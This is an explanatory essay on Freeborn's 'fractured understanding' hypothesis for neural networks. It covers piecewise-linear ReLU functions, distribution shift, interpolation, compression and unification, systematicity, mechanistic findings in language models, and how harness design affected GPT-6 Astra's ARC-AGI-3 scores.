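# Fractured understanding in neural networks: why competence can hold in one regime and fail in the next

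## What a network learns, and what regimes, boundaries and shifts are

One student prepares for an arithmetic test by memorizing sums, such as 7 + 5 = 12 and 13 + 9 = 22. Another learns to line up the digits and carry. The two may earn the same mark on a test of familiar sums, but knowing 7 + 5 doesn't help the first student with 8 + 5, while the second can add any pair of numbers. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, the philosopher David Freeborn uses this comparison to describe artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognition and chatbots. A network can resemble either student or fall somewhere in between.

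Fractured understanding is real but partial. It consists of locally reliable pieces with no common structure connecting them. Freeborn (2026) named the pattern in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* and contrasted it with systematic understanding. Roughly, a system has systematic understanding when its predictions come from an internal model that tracks real regularities, rather than from memorized cases or luck.

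A neural network can answer reliably over one range of cases but fail on others that look much the same to a person. A *regime* is a range of inputs or conditions over which a model's behaviour depends on the same learned regularity. How a regime can end, and why people may not notice in advance, depends on what a network is and what training does to it.

### Parameters, layers and training data

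A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called *parameters*. Its input is a list of numbers. For example, a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 brightness values. Its output is also a list of numbers, which a fixed rule turns into an answer. If the task is to sort pictures into cats and everything else, the output may be a score for each label, with the rule picking the label that has the higher score. Whatever the network has learned is stored in the values of its parameters.

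The function works in stages, or *layers*. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple bent function σ, the activation function, to every entry:

x_j = σ(W_j x_{j−1} + b_j)

Each entry in the new list, together with the weights and constant that produce it, is called a *unit*, and the entry's value for a given input is the unit's *activation*. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For example, Freeborn trained a small network to reproduce the shape of a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The network takes three spatial coordinates, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units each, and returns one number. It has 256 parameters in the first layer, 4,160 in the second and 65 in the last, for a total of 4,481, whereas large language models have billions.

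*Training data* are the examples used to set the network's parameters. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, and the training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. *Test data* are other examples that the procedure never uses to adjust the parameters.

Researchers keep test data apart because a network can do very well on its training data without having learned anything general. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by François Chollet (third edition, 2025), demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the labels are shuffled, so that a picture of a 4 may carry the label 9, even a fairly small network's training loss still falls, though nothing now connects the pictures to the labels. Its performance on held-out pictures does not improve at all. The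 network has *memorized*, meaning it has stored particular cases. *Generalization* is the ability to extract a regularity from the training data and apply it correctly to new cases.

Networks often do some of each. In an example from Chollet's textbook, adding 784 columns of random noise to the 784 pixel values of every digit makes accuracy on held-out digits about one percentage point lower than adding 784 columns of zeros. The digits are equally legible in both cases, but in a finite sample some of the noise happens to correlate with some of the labels, and the network learns these accidental correlations along with the real pattern. This is a mild case of *overfitting*, which means learning patterns that hold in the training sample but not in general.

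Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a high test score shows that a network generalizes to new data from that source. It does not show how the network will perform on data from other sources.

### A function in straight pieces

The commonest activation function in textbook networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any particular input, each unit in a ReLU network is therefore either on, and copies what it receives, or off, and outputs zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so however deep it is, it computes one linear formula, Ax + b (strictly "affine", because of the added constant). A different pattern gives a different formula. The pattern changes only where the number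 entering some unit passes through zero, and both halves of the ReLU agree at zero, so the output bends there without jumping. A ReLU network is thus a set of linear pieces joined continuously, each valid over its own flat-sided region of the input space.

Freeborn compares the result to a geodesic dome, a curved shape built from flat facets. His torus network produces a visibly faceted surface with the hole in the right place. But a thousand flat tiles can lie very close to a sphere and still encode nothing about its symmetry.

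Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, do not divide their input space neatly into regions that each have one linear formula, because several of their operations curve the function smoothly. Their attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and use an exponential function to turn scores into weights. Most transformers also rescale their activations by a measure of the activations' size. Freeborn treats the ReLU network as a convenient illustration of a broader property that he takes transformers to share, which is having enough capacity to fit the same data in many different ways.

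A function small enough to check by hand shows what the straight pieces can and cannot do. Suppose the task is to square a number, and all the training examples lie between 0 and 1. Consider

f(x) = 0.25x + 0.5 ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.5 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5 ReLU(x − 0.75)

These weights come from arithmetic, not training, but a trained network could have the same ones. ReLU units can also produce the term 0.25x, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). As x grows, the three bent terms switch on one after another, and each adds 0.5 to the slope.

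| Range of x | Bent terms switched on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | none | 0.25x |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | one | 0.75x − 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | two | 1.25x − 0.375 |
| above 0.75 | three | 1.75x − 0.75 |

The function equals x² exactly at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It follows a straight line between each pair of neighboring points, and its error on the interval is never more than 1/64, or about 0.016. Anyone who tested it on new numbers between 0 and 1 would conclude that it squares them, to within a small error. At x = 2, however, it gives 2.75 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 16.75 instead of 100.

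Adding units reduces the error on familiar inputs, those between 0 and 1, but hardly helps beyond them. With n equal pieces, the worst error between 0 and 1 is 1/(4n²), so going from four pieces to a hundred reduces it more than six-hundredfold, to 0.000025. Beyond 1, the function continues along its last straight piece, whose slope is 2 − 1/n. Its value at x = 10 therefore rises only from 16.75 to 18.91, about a fifth of the correct value, and even infinitely many pieces would bring it only to 19.

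### Region boundaries, mechanism boundaries and the edge of the data

Discussions of where networks fail use the word "boundary" for at least three different things, and the squaring function helps to keep them apart.

A *region boundary* is a surface in input space where a piecewise-linear network switches from one linear formula to another. The network that approximates the squaring function has three, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The weights determine these boundaries, so anyone who has the weights can compute them.

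A *mechanism boundary* is the point at which a model stops using one internal procedure for a task and starts using another. A student who recalls sums up to 20 from memory and works out larger ones by carrying has a mechanism boundary at 20. If both methods are sound, an examiner can't find the boundary from her marks and would have to learn how she works. The same holds for a network. One procedure may also cover many linear regions. For example, the four pieces of the squaring function all follow one scheme, which is to join exact values with straight lines. If each piece counted as a separate procedure, "mechanism boundary" would mean the same thing as "region boundary".

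The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come, and here it covers the interval from 0 to 1. The *edge of the training distribution* is where those examples run out. This boundary is a property of the data, so the weights alone do not determine it.

An input can cross all three region boundaries between 0 and 1 without harm, yet the answer goes badly wrong between 1 and 10, where there are no boundaries. The function's formula does not change at x = 1, where the data ends, and the same terms stay switched on. Past that point, the answer falls short by exactly (x − 1)(x − 0.75). This shortfall starts too small to notice and grows without a sudden jump, from 0.035 at 1.1 to 1.25 at 2 and 83.25 at 10.

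One hand-built function proves only that the boundaries can fall in different places. Whether region boundaries do harm in large trained networks is an empirical question. Freeborn suspects that they sometimes do, since a small change can move an input across one. Classifiers also have a *decision boundary*, where the highest-scoring label changes. It need not coincide with any of the other boundaries, because two labels' scores can swap order in the middle of a linear region.

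### Kinds of distribution shift

In practice, models are often used in conditions that differ somewhat from those of their training. Inputs that run past the end of a line, as x did, are less common. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, and statisticians classify these shifts by what has changed. Here x is the input, y is the correct label, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given an input.

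In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a system that learned to recognize animals from daytime photographs may have to work at night, when the pictures look different but a fox should still be labeled a fox. Testing the squaring function at x = 10 is also a covariate shift, because the rule y = x² stays the same.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each label occurs, while examples of each label look the same as before. For example, a program that diagnoses influenza from symptoms might be trained in winter and still be in use in summer. Suppose that 90% of patients with influenza have a fever and a cough, as do 10% of patients without it. If half of all winter patients have influenza, a patient with these symptoms has it with probability 0.9. If only 2% of summer patients have it, the probability falls to about 0.16. The program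 will therefore diagnose influenza far too often in summer, even though the symptoms of the disease have not changed.

*Concept shift* is the usual term for a change in the relation between input and label that has a cause other than label frequencies. For example, a model that learned house prices from sales ten years ago will misprice the same house today, even if the house hasn't changed.

Real shifts often mix these, but the distinction affects what an investigator can infer from a failure. A network that had learned the actual rule for squaring would still give correct answers under a covariate shift, so failure under such a shift is some evidence that the network learned something narrower than the rule. Failure under concept shift is not evidence of this, because even the best possible model of last decade's housing market would misprice the house today. Failure under covariate shift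 can also be due to the input, as when a photograph is so dark that it no longer contains the answer. One familiar reason networks fail under covariate shift is that they have learned a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts well on the training data but is not the rule the task was meant to teach.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

When the input has one dimension, as in the squaring example, it is fair to say that networks succeed when they *interpolate* between known cases and fail when they *extrapolate* beyond them. This description becomes problematic when the input has many dimensions, as nearly all real inputs do.

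The usual way to make "between" precise is the *convex hull* of the training points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, it is the interval from the smallest point to the largest. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use this definition and argue that interpolation in this sense almost never happens. They start from a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about eleven trillion points. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it is a number with well over a hundred digits, while the training set has only tens of thousands of images. These figures are only a guide to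 scale, because the theorem describes a limit and an idealized cloud of points, but real images show the same pattern. When the researchers kept only part of each picture, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels kept, and was negligible long before they reached the full image.

One might hope that the network's own internal description of an image, which is more orderly than raw pixels, would bring new cases back inside. Taking 10 randomly chosen activations from a trained image network, Balestriero and colleagues found 90% or more of test images within the hull on each of three datasets. With 30 activations the share was 14% on MNIST and 1% or less on the other two. The full description had 512. Since the network classifies most such images correctly, being outside the hull cannot be what makes it fail. (The geometry of raw images is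 a fact about data, and newer networks do not change it.)

Chollet draws the boundary differently, using the *manifold hypothesis*, which holds that natural data occupy a small, smoothly connected part of the space of possible inputs, called a *latent manifold*. Almost no grid of 784 brightness values looks like a digit, yet one handwritten digit can be gradually turned into another through shapes that all look like digits. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, a network generalizes by interpolating along an approximation of this manifold. This is different from averaging pixels, because the average of two digits is usually not a digit. That weakens the hull criterion more than the book makes explicit, since the average of two training images lies inside the hull by definition, even when it is nothing the network ought to recognize.

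The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If training points are spaced around a circle, a new point on the circle lies between two neighbours along the curve but outside the polygon that joins the training points, however many there are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates much the same point in two dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues tested a curved manifold with a single underlying dimension and found that exponentially many samples were still needed for new points to fall inside the hull, because the number depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that contains the data. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Chollet's claim, since he never required the new point to be in the hull. Freeborn also thinks both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions are extrapolation relative to the hull but close to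 interpolation on the manifold.

Nobody can write the manifold down for photographs or for language, which weakens the manifold account. Without an independent measurement, the account risks becoming circular, because every success can be counted as on the manifold and every failure as off it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, attempted such a measurement. He compressed the activations of a network's last hidden layer with a second network and found that a few dimensions were enough, and that better models needed fewer. Most test samples fell inside the training hull in that compressed space, but even there, being inside the hull did not seem to be the criterion that mattered.

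Whether a new input lies between the training examples also depends on how the input is encoded. Freeborn describes a 2018 experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which a three-layer network was trained on a few even numbers to return its input unchanged. It handled nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. This is a failure of interpolation if the inputs are treated as points on the number line, where 7 lies between 6 and 8, but a failure of extrapolation if they are written in binary, where every odd number ends in 1 and no training example did. A network this small doesn't show what current models can do with numbers, but the ambiguity does not depend on network size. For high-dimensional data, it is therefore better to think of the edge of the training distribution as the region where examples become sparse in the features that determine the answer. Identifying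 those features for a given network requires experiments on it.

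## What systematic understanding requires

A student who can add and one who has memorized enough sums can get the same test score. Freeborn's definition of systematic understanding is meant to capture the difference between them, in terms broad enough to cover a child, a computer program or a colony of bees. The definition involves an agent that makes predictions, a target system that the predictions are about, and a property of that system. It specifies a property because an agent can understand one feature of a system and not another.

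An agent systematically understands a property insofar as four conditions hold:

1. The agent contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target system.
2. The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
3. Bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target system.
4. The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn gives the example of a physics student with pen and paper who wants to know how many nuclei in a radioactive sample will remain at a given time. Her model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, in which the number of nuclei N falls at a rate proportional to N. The equation treats decay as smooth, although real nuclei decay one at a time and at random. It is still adequate, meaning good enough for the purpose, if she only wants the expected number. Because the same equation could also describe a cup of coffee cooling, she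 needs bridge principles to tie its symbols to the sample: t is the time on the laboratory clock, N is the number of undecayed nuclei, and λ comes from a table of half-lives.

In a neural network, the bridge principles are the fixed encoding and decoding steps that make the network's numbers represent a target system, such as turning a photograph into brightness values and picking the label with the highest score. The derivation condition rules out cases where an outside researcher derives the answer. For example, researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate model that reads a piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain the information, but its answers don't count as the system's own unless the probe runs as part of the system.

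Freeborn's everyday example is a child who can sort pets she has never met into cats and dogs, even if she can't explain how. Two systems to compare with her are a lookup table that stores the exact pixel values of ten thousand labeled photographs and a trained image classifier.

| Condition | Lookup table | Child | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate model | Only for the stored photographs | Yes, for ordinary pets | Yes, if it is accurate on new photographs |
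| Tracks without memorizing | No | Yes | Depends on which features it uses |
| Bridge principles | Yes, a fixed code for pictures and labels | Yes, her senses and her words for the animals | Yes, pixel encoding and a rule for picking a label |
| Derives the answer itself | No, it only retrieves a stored label | Yes | Yes, by running the network |

Bridge principles are easy to obtain, since even the lookup table has them. It is harder to determine whether a classifier tracks the difference between cats and dogs or only something correlated with it, and Freeborn offers two ways to do so.

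### Stability under changes that should not matter

One of them is a robustness test. Let ω be a situation in the target system, such as a particular cat on a particular sofa, and let p̂(S, ω) be the system's prediction for it. Let Π be a *perturbation family*, a set of changes that leave the correct answer intact. A system that isn't merely memorizing should satisfy

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

for every situation ω in the intended domain and every change π in Π. If someone dims the lamp or moves the cat to a lawn, the answer should still be "cat". The lookup table fails as soon as a single pixel changes.

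The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly stable, so a model must also be accurate. The formula also covers only changes that preserve the correct answer. When a change alters the answer but not the rule, the prediction should change by the right amount. For example, adding 1 to one of the numbers in a sum should raise the prediction by 1.

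Which changes belong in Π depends on what we want to know. Dyeing a cat's fur changes its color but not its species. Turning a photograph of a cat upside down shouldn't affect the label "cat", but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. Freeborn accepts that the choice is relative to our interests and leaves it to the bridge principles. For a physical prediction, Π might contain changes that preserve the relevant conserved quantities, and for an algebra problem it might contain renamings of the variables.

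The drawback is that whether a system passes depends on the choice of Π. If Π is small enough, almost any system passes, and if it includes photographs too dark to show an animal, no system can. Calling a classifier robust therefore means little until someone has specified the changes, preferably before seeing the results, as the designers of perturbation benchmarks try to do.

The robustness test cannot detect memorization that covers every possible question. In addition modulo 113, the task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a lookup table can store every answer. Such a table is never wrong, and it stays correct under every change within the domain, such as swapping the two numbers.

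### How long a description has to be

What the complete table lacks is economy. The *minimum description length* framework treats learning as a search for the shortest full description of the data. If D is the data and H is a hypothesis about them, the total length is

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to list whatever the hypothesis leaves open or gets wrong. The hypothesis compresses the data only if L(H) + L(D | H) is less than L(D), the number of bits needed to list the data outright.

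In addition modulo 113, each answer is one of 113 numbers and costs log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. All 12,769 answers together cost about 87,000 bits. In the programming language Python, the rule is (a+b)%113. That is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character. (Python itself also takes bits to describe, but this is a fixed cost that all programs in the language share.)

Patchworks lie between these extremes. One student might know ordinary addition but not the wrap-around, and memorize the 6,328 sums that come to 113 or more. Another might have a separate rule for each first number, such as (b+5)%113 for adding 5 and (b+6)%113 for adding 6, without noticing that the rules have anything in common.

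| Description | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| Table of all the answers | 87,000 |
| Ordinary addition, plus a table of the sums that wrap around | 43,000 |
| A separate rule for each of the 113 first numbers | 9,000 |
| One rule | 72 |

The gap widens as the task grows. With a modulus of 1,009, the table takes about 10 million bits, while the rule grows by only one character. Freeborn uses this difference to characterize memorization, in which the length of the description grows with the number of cases rather than with the complexity of the regularity behind them.

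This measure is harder to apply to a real network. Freeborn trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, and its dimensions imply more than 400,000 parameters. At the usual 32 bits each, they occupy over 13 million bits, about 150 times as much as the table, and this number does not change when the network learns the rule. The relevant quantity is the *effective* description length, which researchers can only estimate. It excludes any detail in the parameters that doesn't affect what the network does.

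Even if researchers could measure compression exactly, it would not be sufficient for understanding. Suppose a classifier trains on 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and the rule "grass means dog" gives the right label for 980 of them. Listing all the labels takes 1,000 bits. Identifying the 20 exceptions takes only about 140, which leaves more than 800 bits for describing what grass looks like. The rule may therefore compress the labels well. It also works on new photographs from the same source, so it isn't memorization, but it fails on photographs of cats on grass.

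Freeborn therefore requires the compressed regularities to hold across the perturbation family. He treats compression and robustness as complementary tests. Both are needed, because the complete table fails only the compression test and the grass rule fails only the robustness test.

### Theories whose parts support each other

A system could do well on both tests in several separate areas and still lack unification, if nothing connects those areas. Freeborn explains unification through the work of two other philosophers. Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that scientists understand more when they can reuse a few patterns of reasoning to derive what happens in many different cases. Newton's laws, for example, cover cannonballs, planets and tides, which leaves fewer facts that we simply have to accept. On Ioannis Votsis's (2015) account, evidence for one part of a unified theory also supports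 the other parts. He calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, each of which rests on its own evidence.

A student who uses 113 separate rules for modular addition, one for each number she might add, has a needlessly complicated theory of it. Her adding 5 correctly is no reason to think she can add 6. If she instead uses a single rule for every number, each correct answer is evidence that she will get the others right.

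Systematic understanding is difficult to judge from the outside. An examiner who sees a student add 5 correctly will expect her to be able to add 6, because people who can do one can normally do the other. That expectation is based on knowledge of people, and it may be wrong for a network whose internal organization nobody has studied.

Freeborn treats unification as part of a separate *ideal of scientific understanding*, along with explicit symbols and derivation from more basic principles, rather than as one of his four conditions. Much human understanding falls short of this ideal, including a physicist's ability to catch a ball. A fractured system lacks unification but can still satisfy the four conditions to some degree within each of its regimes, so fractured understanding is not the opposite of systematic understanding.

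Philosophers disagree about whether unifying explanations of neural networks are possible. According to Freeborn, Prasetya (2022) argued that on Kitcher's account they are not, because explaining an output means tracing millions of parameter values specific to that network, so every network needs its own derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that a less unifying explanation is still an explanation, and that researchers can use the same methods of analysis on many networks. Their reply concerns our explanations of networks, not whether a network's own model of its task is unified. Freeborn thinks that varies from one network to another.

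### Systematicity

The word "systematic" has an older use in debates about neural networks. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the cat chased the dog can also think that the dog chased the cat, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. They called this *systematicity* and argued that neural networks lack it and are therefore not viable models of the mind.

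This standard differs from Freeborn's, which applies to one property at a time. By his criteria, the network that learned the shape of a torus has some understanding that the surface has one hole. But nothing suggests that it has parts it could rearrange to represent a different surface, so it may still lack systematicity.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to meet the challenge by experiment. They trained a standard kind of network on a long series of small language tasks in which the meanings of made-up words kept changing, so the network could not rely on stored meanings and had to combine the ones it had just seen. They called this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Baroni gives an example of this ability in *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, written for ICREA, the Catalan research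 institution where he works. A network that already knows "twice" and then learns the new verb "to tiktok" should immediately understand "to tiktok twice".

Lake and Baroni tested people and networks on the same tasks, which included learning instructions from a few examples and an instruction task they call "open-ended". Of the seven models they considered, only the MLC network was as systematic and as flexible as people. Symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid, and the other neural networks were flexible but unsystematic.

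The result is good evidence against the claim that networks *cannot* be systematic. It does less to answer another part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, that human thought is systematic as a matter of course and a theory of the mind should explain why. They argued that if thinking consists of rearranging symbols, systematicity follows from the design. Lake and Baroni's network instead acquired it through training aimed specifically at that skill.

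Large language models aren't trained this way, at least not in such a pure form. According to Devitt, who announced the study for New York University, people and the MLC network both did better than the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but that comparison is now out of date. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of OpenAI's flagship model. It reproduces notes that the model wrote in its own shorthand while playing, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The notes combine a few operations with different objects and amounts, the kind of recombination that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They are not a controlled test of systematicity, but they make it hard to maintain that the ability is missing altogether.

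### Tiers of understanding, and a mixture of mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look at what happens inside the models. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

At the lowest tier, *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. It does this with a *feature*, a direction in the space of its activations that corresponds to some entity or property. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into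 facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can include tracking a changing situation, such as a board game. *Principled understanding* is the top tier, in which one procedure connects many facts, as when a network computes sums it previously retrieved from memory. Estimates of a network's internal complexity typically fall when this happens, so principled understanding is close to what Freeborn means by a unified model.

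The tiers describe individual mechanisms, and Beckmann and Queloz find that one language model contains mechanisms from every tier, along with memorized text and crude shortcuts. Many of these work on the same question in parallel. For example, when Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" activate a pathway that raises the scores of sports in general, including football. The name activates another pathway, which raises basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The model adds the two effects to produce its answer.

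The pathways cooperate in this case, but they can also conflict. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit that processed the logical form correctly and other mechanisms that responded to whether the content was plausible. These other mechanisms outweighed the logical circuit, so the model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being edible fruits than an equally valid one that called apples "vegetations" and vegetations "institutions".

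There is also evidence that the mixture is partly separable. Beckmann and Queloz report that Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's weights that matter only in special cases. The model became much worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

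These findings show a gap in Freeborn's four conditions. They require a system to contain a good model and to be able to use it, but they don't require that model to determine the answer when other mechanisms favor a different one. The robustness condition fills the gap. Replacing the words in a syllogism doesn't change its validity, so a system that judges the two arguments about apples differently fails that condition, whatever circuits it contains.

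Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in behavior cannot show whether a model relies on unifying mechanisms or on many heuristics. This seems too pessimistic, since comparing the two syllogisms is a behavioral test and provides some evidence. But they are right that a high average score is compatible with either. Newer models score far higher on most tests than Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5, which date from 2024, but their scores alone don't show that the mixture of mechanisms has disappeared.

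### Causes and thresholds

Freeborn calls his definition "thin" and deliberately leaves causation out of it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A system that predicts storms from barometer readings could meet the four conditions quite well as long as nobody touches the needle, but many people would say it doesn't understand storms. Freeborn suggests that a causal version of his account could require the model to get P(p | do(X = x)) right, the probability of p when someone *sets* X to x, as well as P(p | X = x), the probability when someone *observes* that X equals x.

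The existing definition can already answer part of this objection. If the perturbation family includes moving the needle by hand, the barometer system fails because its prediction changes while the weather doesn't. But this doesn't test whether a system can identify which interventions *would* change the weather. The objection is therefore serious for subjects such as medicine or meteorology, but has little force for the number of holes in a torus or the remainder of a sum, where there are no causes to get right.

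Another complaint is that the definition gives no threshold, so it can't be used to decide whether or not a network understands its subject. In Freeborn's account, the astronomer Tycho Brahe had a limited understanding of planetary orbits, because he could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler understood more, because he could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Newton understood still more, because he could derive the ellipse from an inverse-square law.

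The lack of a threshold is only a minor defect in itself. Physics alone doesn't determine how strong a bridge must be either, and engineers decide that from the traffic they expect. A more awkward problem is that Freeborn's degrees of understanding depend on both the amount of compression and the width of the perturbation family, and the definition gives no way to weigh one against the other. It therefore can't rank a network with a compact rule that works over a narrow range against one with a sprawling patchwork that is stable over a much wider range.

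### The network or the whole pipeline

Freeborn attributes understanding to the whole computational pipeline, including the encoding and decoding steps, rather than to the network alone. He argues that without those steps, the network's numbers wouldn't represent anything. The danger is that the people who build the pipeline may supply the understanding themselves.

Freeborn's experiment with Brahe's observations of Mars illustrates this. One system predicted the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. The other had Kepler's elliptical orbits built in and only had to find the values that fitted the data. It found an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn concedes that it is debatable how much credit the learned part deserves.

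To limit such credit, he counts a surrounding step as part of the agent only if it is fixed at deployment, runs automatically and contributes to the system's normal operation. A stronger requirement is that the step be stably integrated with the learned component. These restrictions exclude help that a researcher provides after the fact, but the built-in ellipse meets all of them.

GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results provide a test on a much larger system. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize ran Astra with two *harnesses*, which are software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private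 reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories. "Reasoning effort" in the table is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

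The Next Web article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Results for an earlier model suggest that the headline goes too far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI's explanation is that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the explanation is specific and plausible. Astra scored above 96% with similar support. The two models played different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but the harness alone is unlikely to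 account for such a large gap between them.

Unlike the built-in ellipse, which contains part of the answer, the Adapter contains nothing about the rules of any game. Any model of a game that Astra builds comes from the network, and the harness affects how much of that model is kept until the next move. By Freeborn's criteria the Adapter can count as part of the agent, since OpenAI uses the same kind of memory settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. But the Standard harness is also fixed and automatic, so the definition gives two agents with different degrees of understanding and does not determine how much Astra understands by itself.

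The robustness test also depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the network, changing the harness leaves the rules of the game intact, so the change arguably belongs in the perturbation family, and Astra then fails badly. If the agent is the whole pipeline, changing the harness replaces one agent with another, so the comparison doesn't measure the stability of either. The first reading is somewhat harsh, because the Standard harness removes the model's earlier reasoning as well as presenting the game differently. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move and had only her notes would probably play worse too, and most observers would blame her memory before doubting her understanding of the game.

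## The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis and the argument for it

Freeborn's hypothesis concerns what training usually produces. He argues that deep networks are well suited to acquiring some real systematic understanding, but that this understanding tends to fall short of the unified, explicit theories that scientists hope for. Freeborn calls this the *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* and describes five forms that the shortfall can take:

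- *Symbolic misalignment* means that a network computes with variables other than the natural ones for its subject. For example, a network trained on the board game Othello keeps track of which discs are "mine" and "theirs", where a person would think of black and white.
- *Non-reducibility* means that a network relies on many mappings that work locally instead of a few general principles. One of Freeborn's two Mars predictors fitted a curve of the planet's position against the date, with no orbit from which the curve would follow.
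- *Local fracturing* means that competence lasts only while inputs stay within the same region of the network's internal partition. A classifier would show this if brightening a photograph of a cat very slightly carried it over a region boundary and changed the label to "dog".
- *Proxy-dependent fragmentation* means that a network has learned a regularity that holds in its training data but not elsewhere, such as "grass means dog".
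- *Representational fragmentation* means that a network has spread out and mixed together the factors behind its answers, so they can't be recombined. An image generator would have this defect if nothing inside it could change the color of an apple without also changing its shape.

A network can have one of these faults without the others. The Othello network's variables are unfamiliar, but they apply to every square of the board, and "grass means dog" is a single rule rather than a patchwork. Evidence for one fault therefore does not automatically support the others. By Votsis's standard, the hypothesis would be somewhat monstrous if nothing connected its parts. Freeborn connects them by attributing them all to training, which rewards low loss on the training data but not natural variables, general principles or separable factors.

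Freeborn claims that networks tend to have fractured understanding, not that they always do. His four worked examples (the torus, Mars, modular addition and Othello) show that networks can acquire some understanding, and a few details show how it can be fractured, but they don't measure how common fracture is. That would take a broad sample of trained networks and a way of scoring each one. Freeborn treats language models separately because he thinks people often confuse whether a model understands language with whether that gives it any understanding of the world that language describes. The separation isn't complete, though, since he cites research on how language models do arithmetic as an example of fracture.

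### Why patchworks might be the default

Freeborn explains the tendency with what he calls the *conditionality thesis*, that fragmentation is the default and unification happens only under certain conditions. The argument depends on three claims about *patchwork solutions*, which handle different cases by unconnected means, whereas a *unified solution* uses one structure to produce the answers over the whole domain.

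*Availability* is the claim that a network with enough parameters can represent patchworks, because it can devote separate resources to different parts of the input space.

*Discoverability* is the claim that training tends to reach fractured solutions first. Training makes small changes that each lower the loss a little, so it can improve the answers for one group of cases without connecting that group to another that follows the same rule. The common rule is harder to find.

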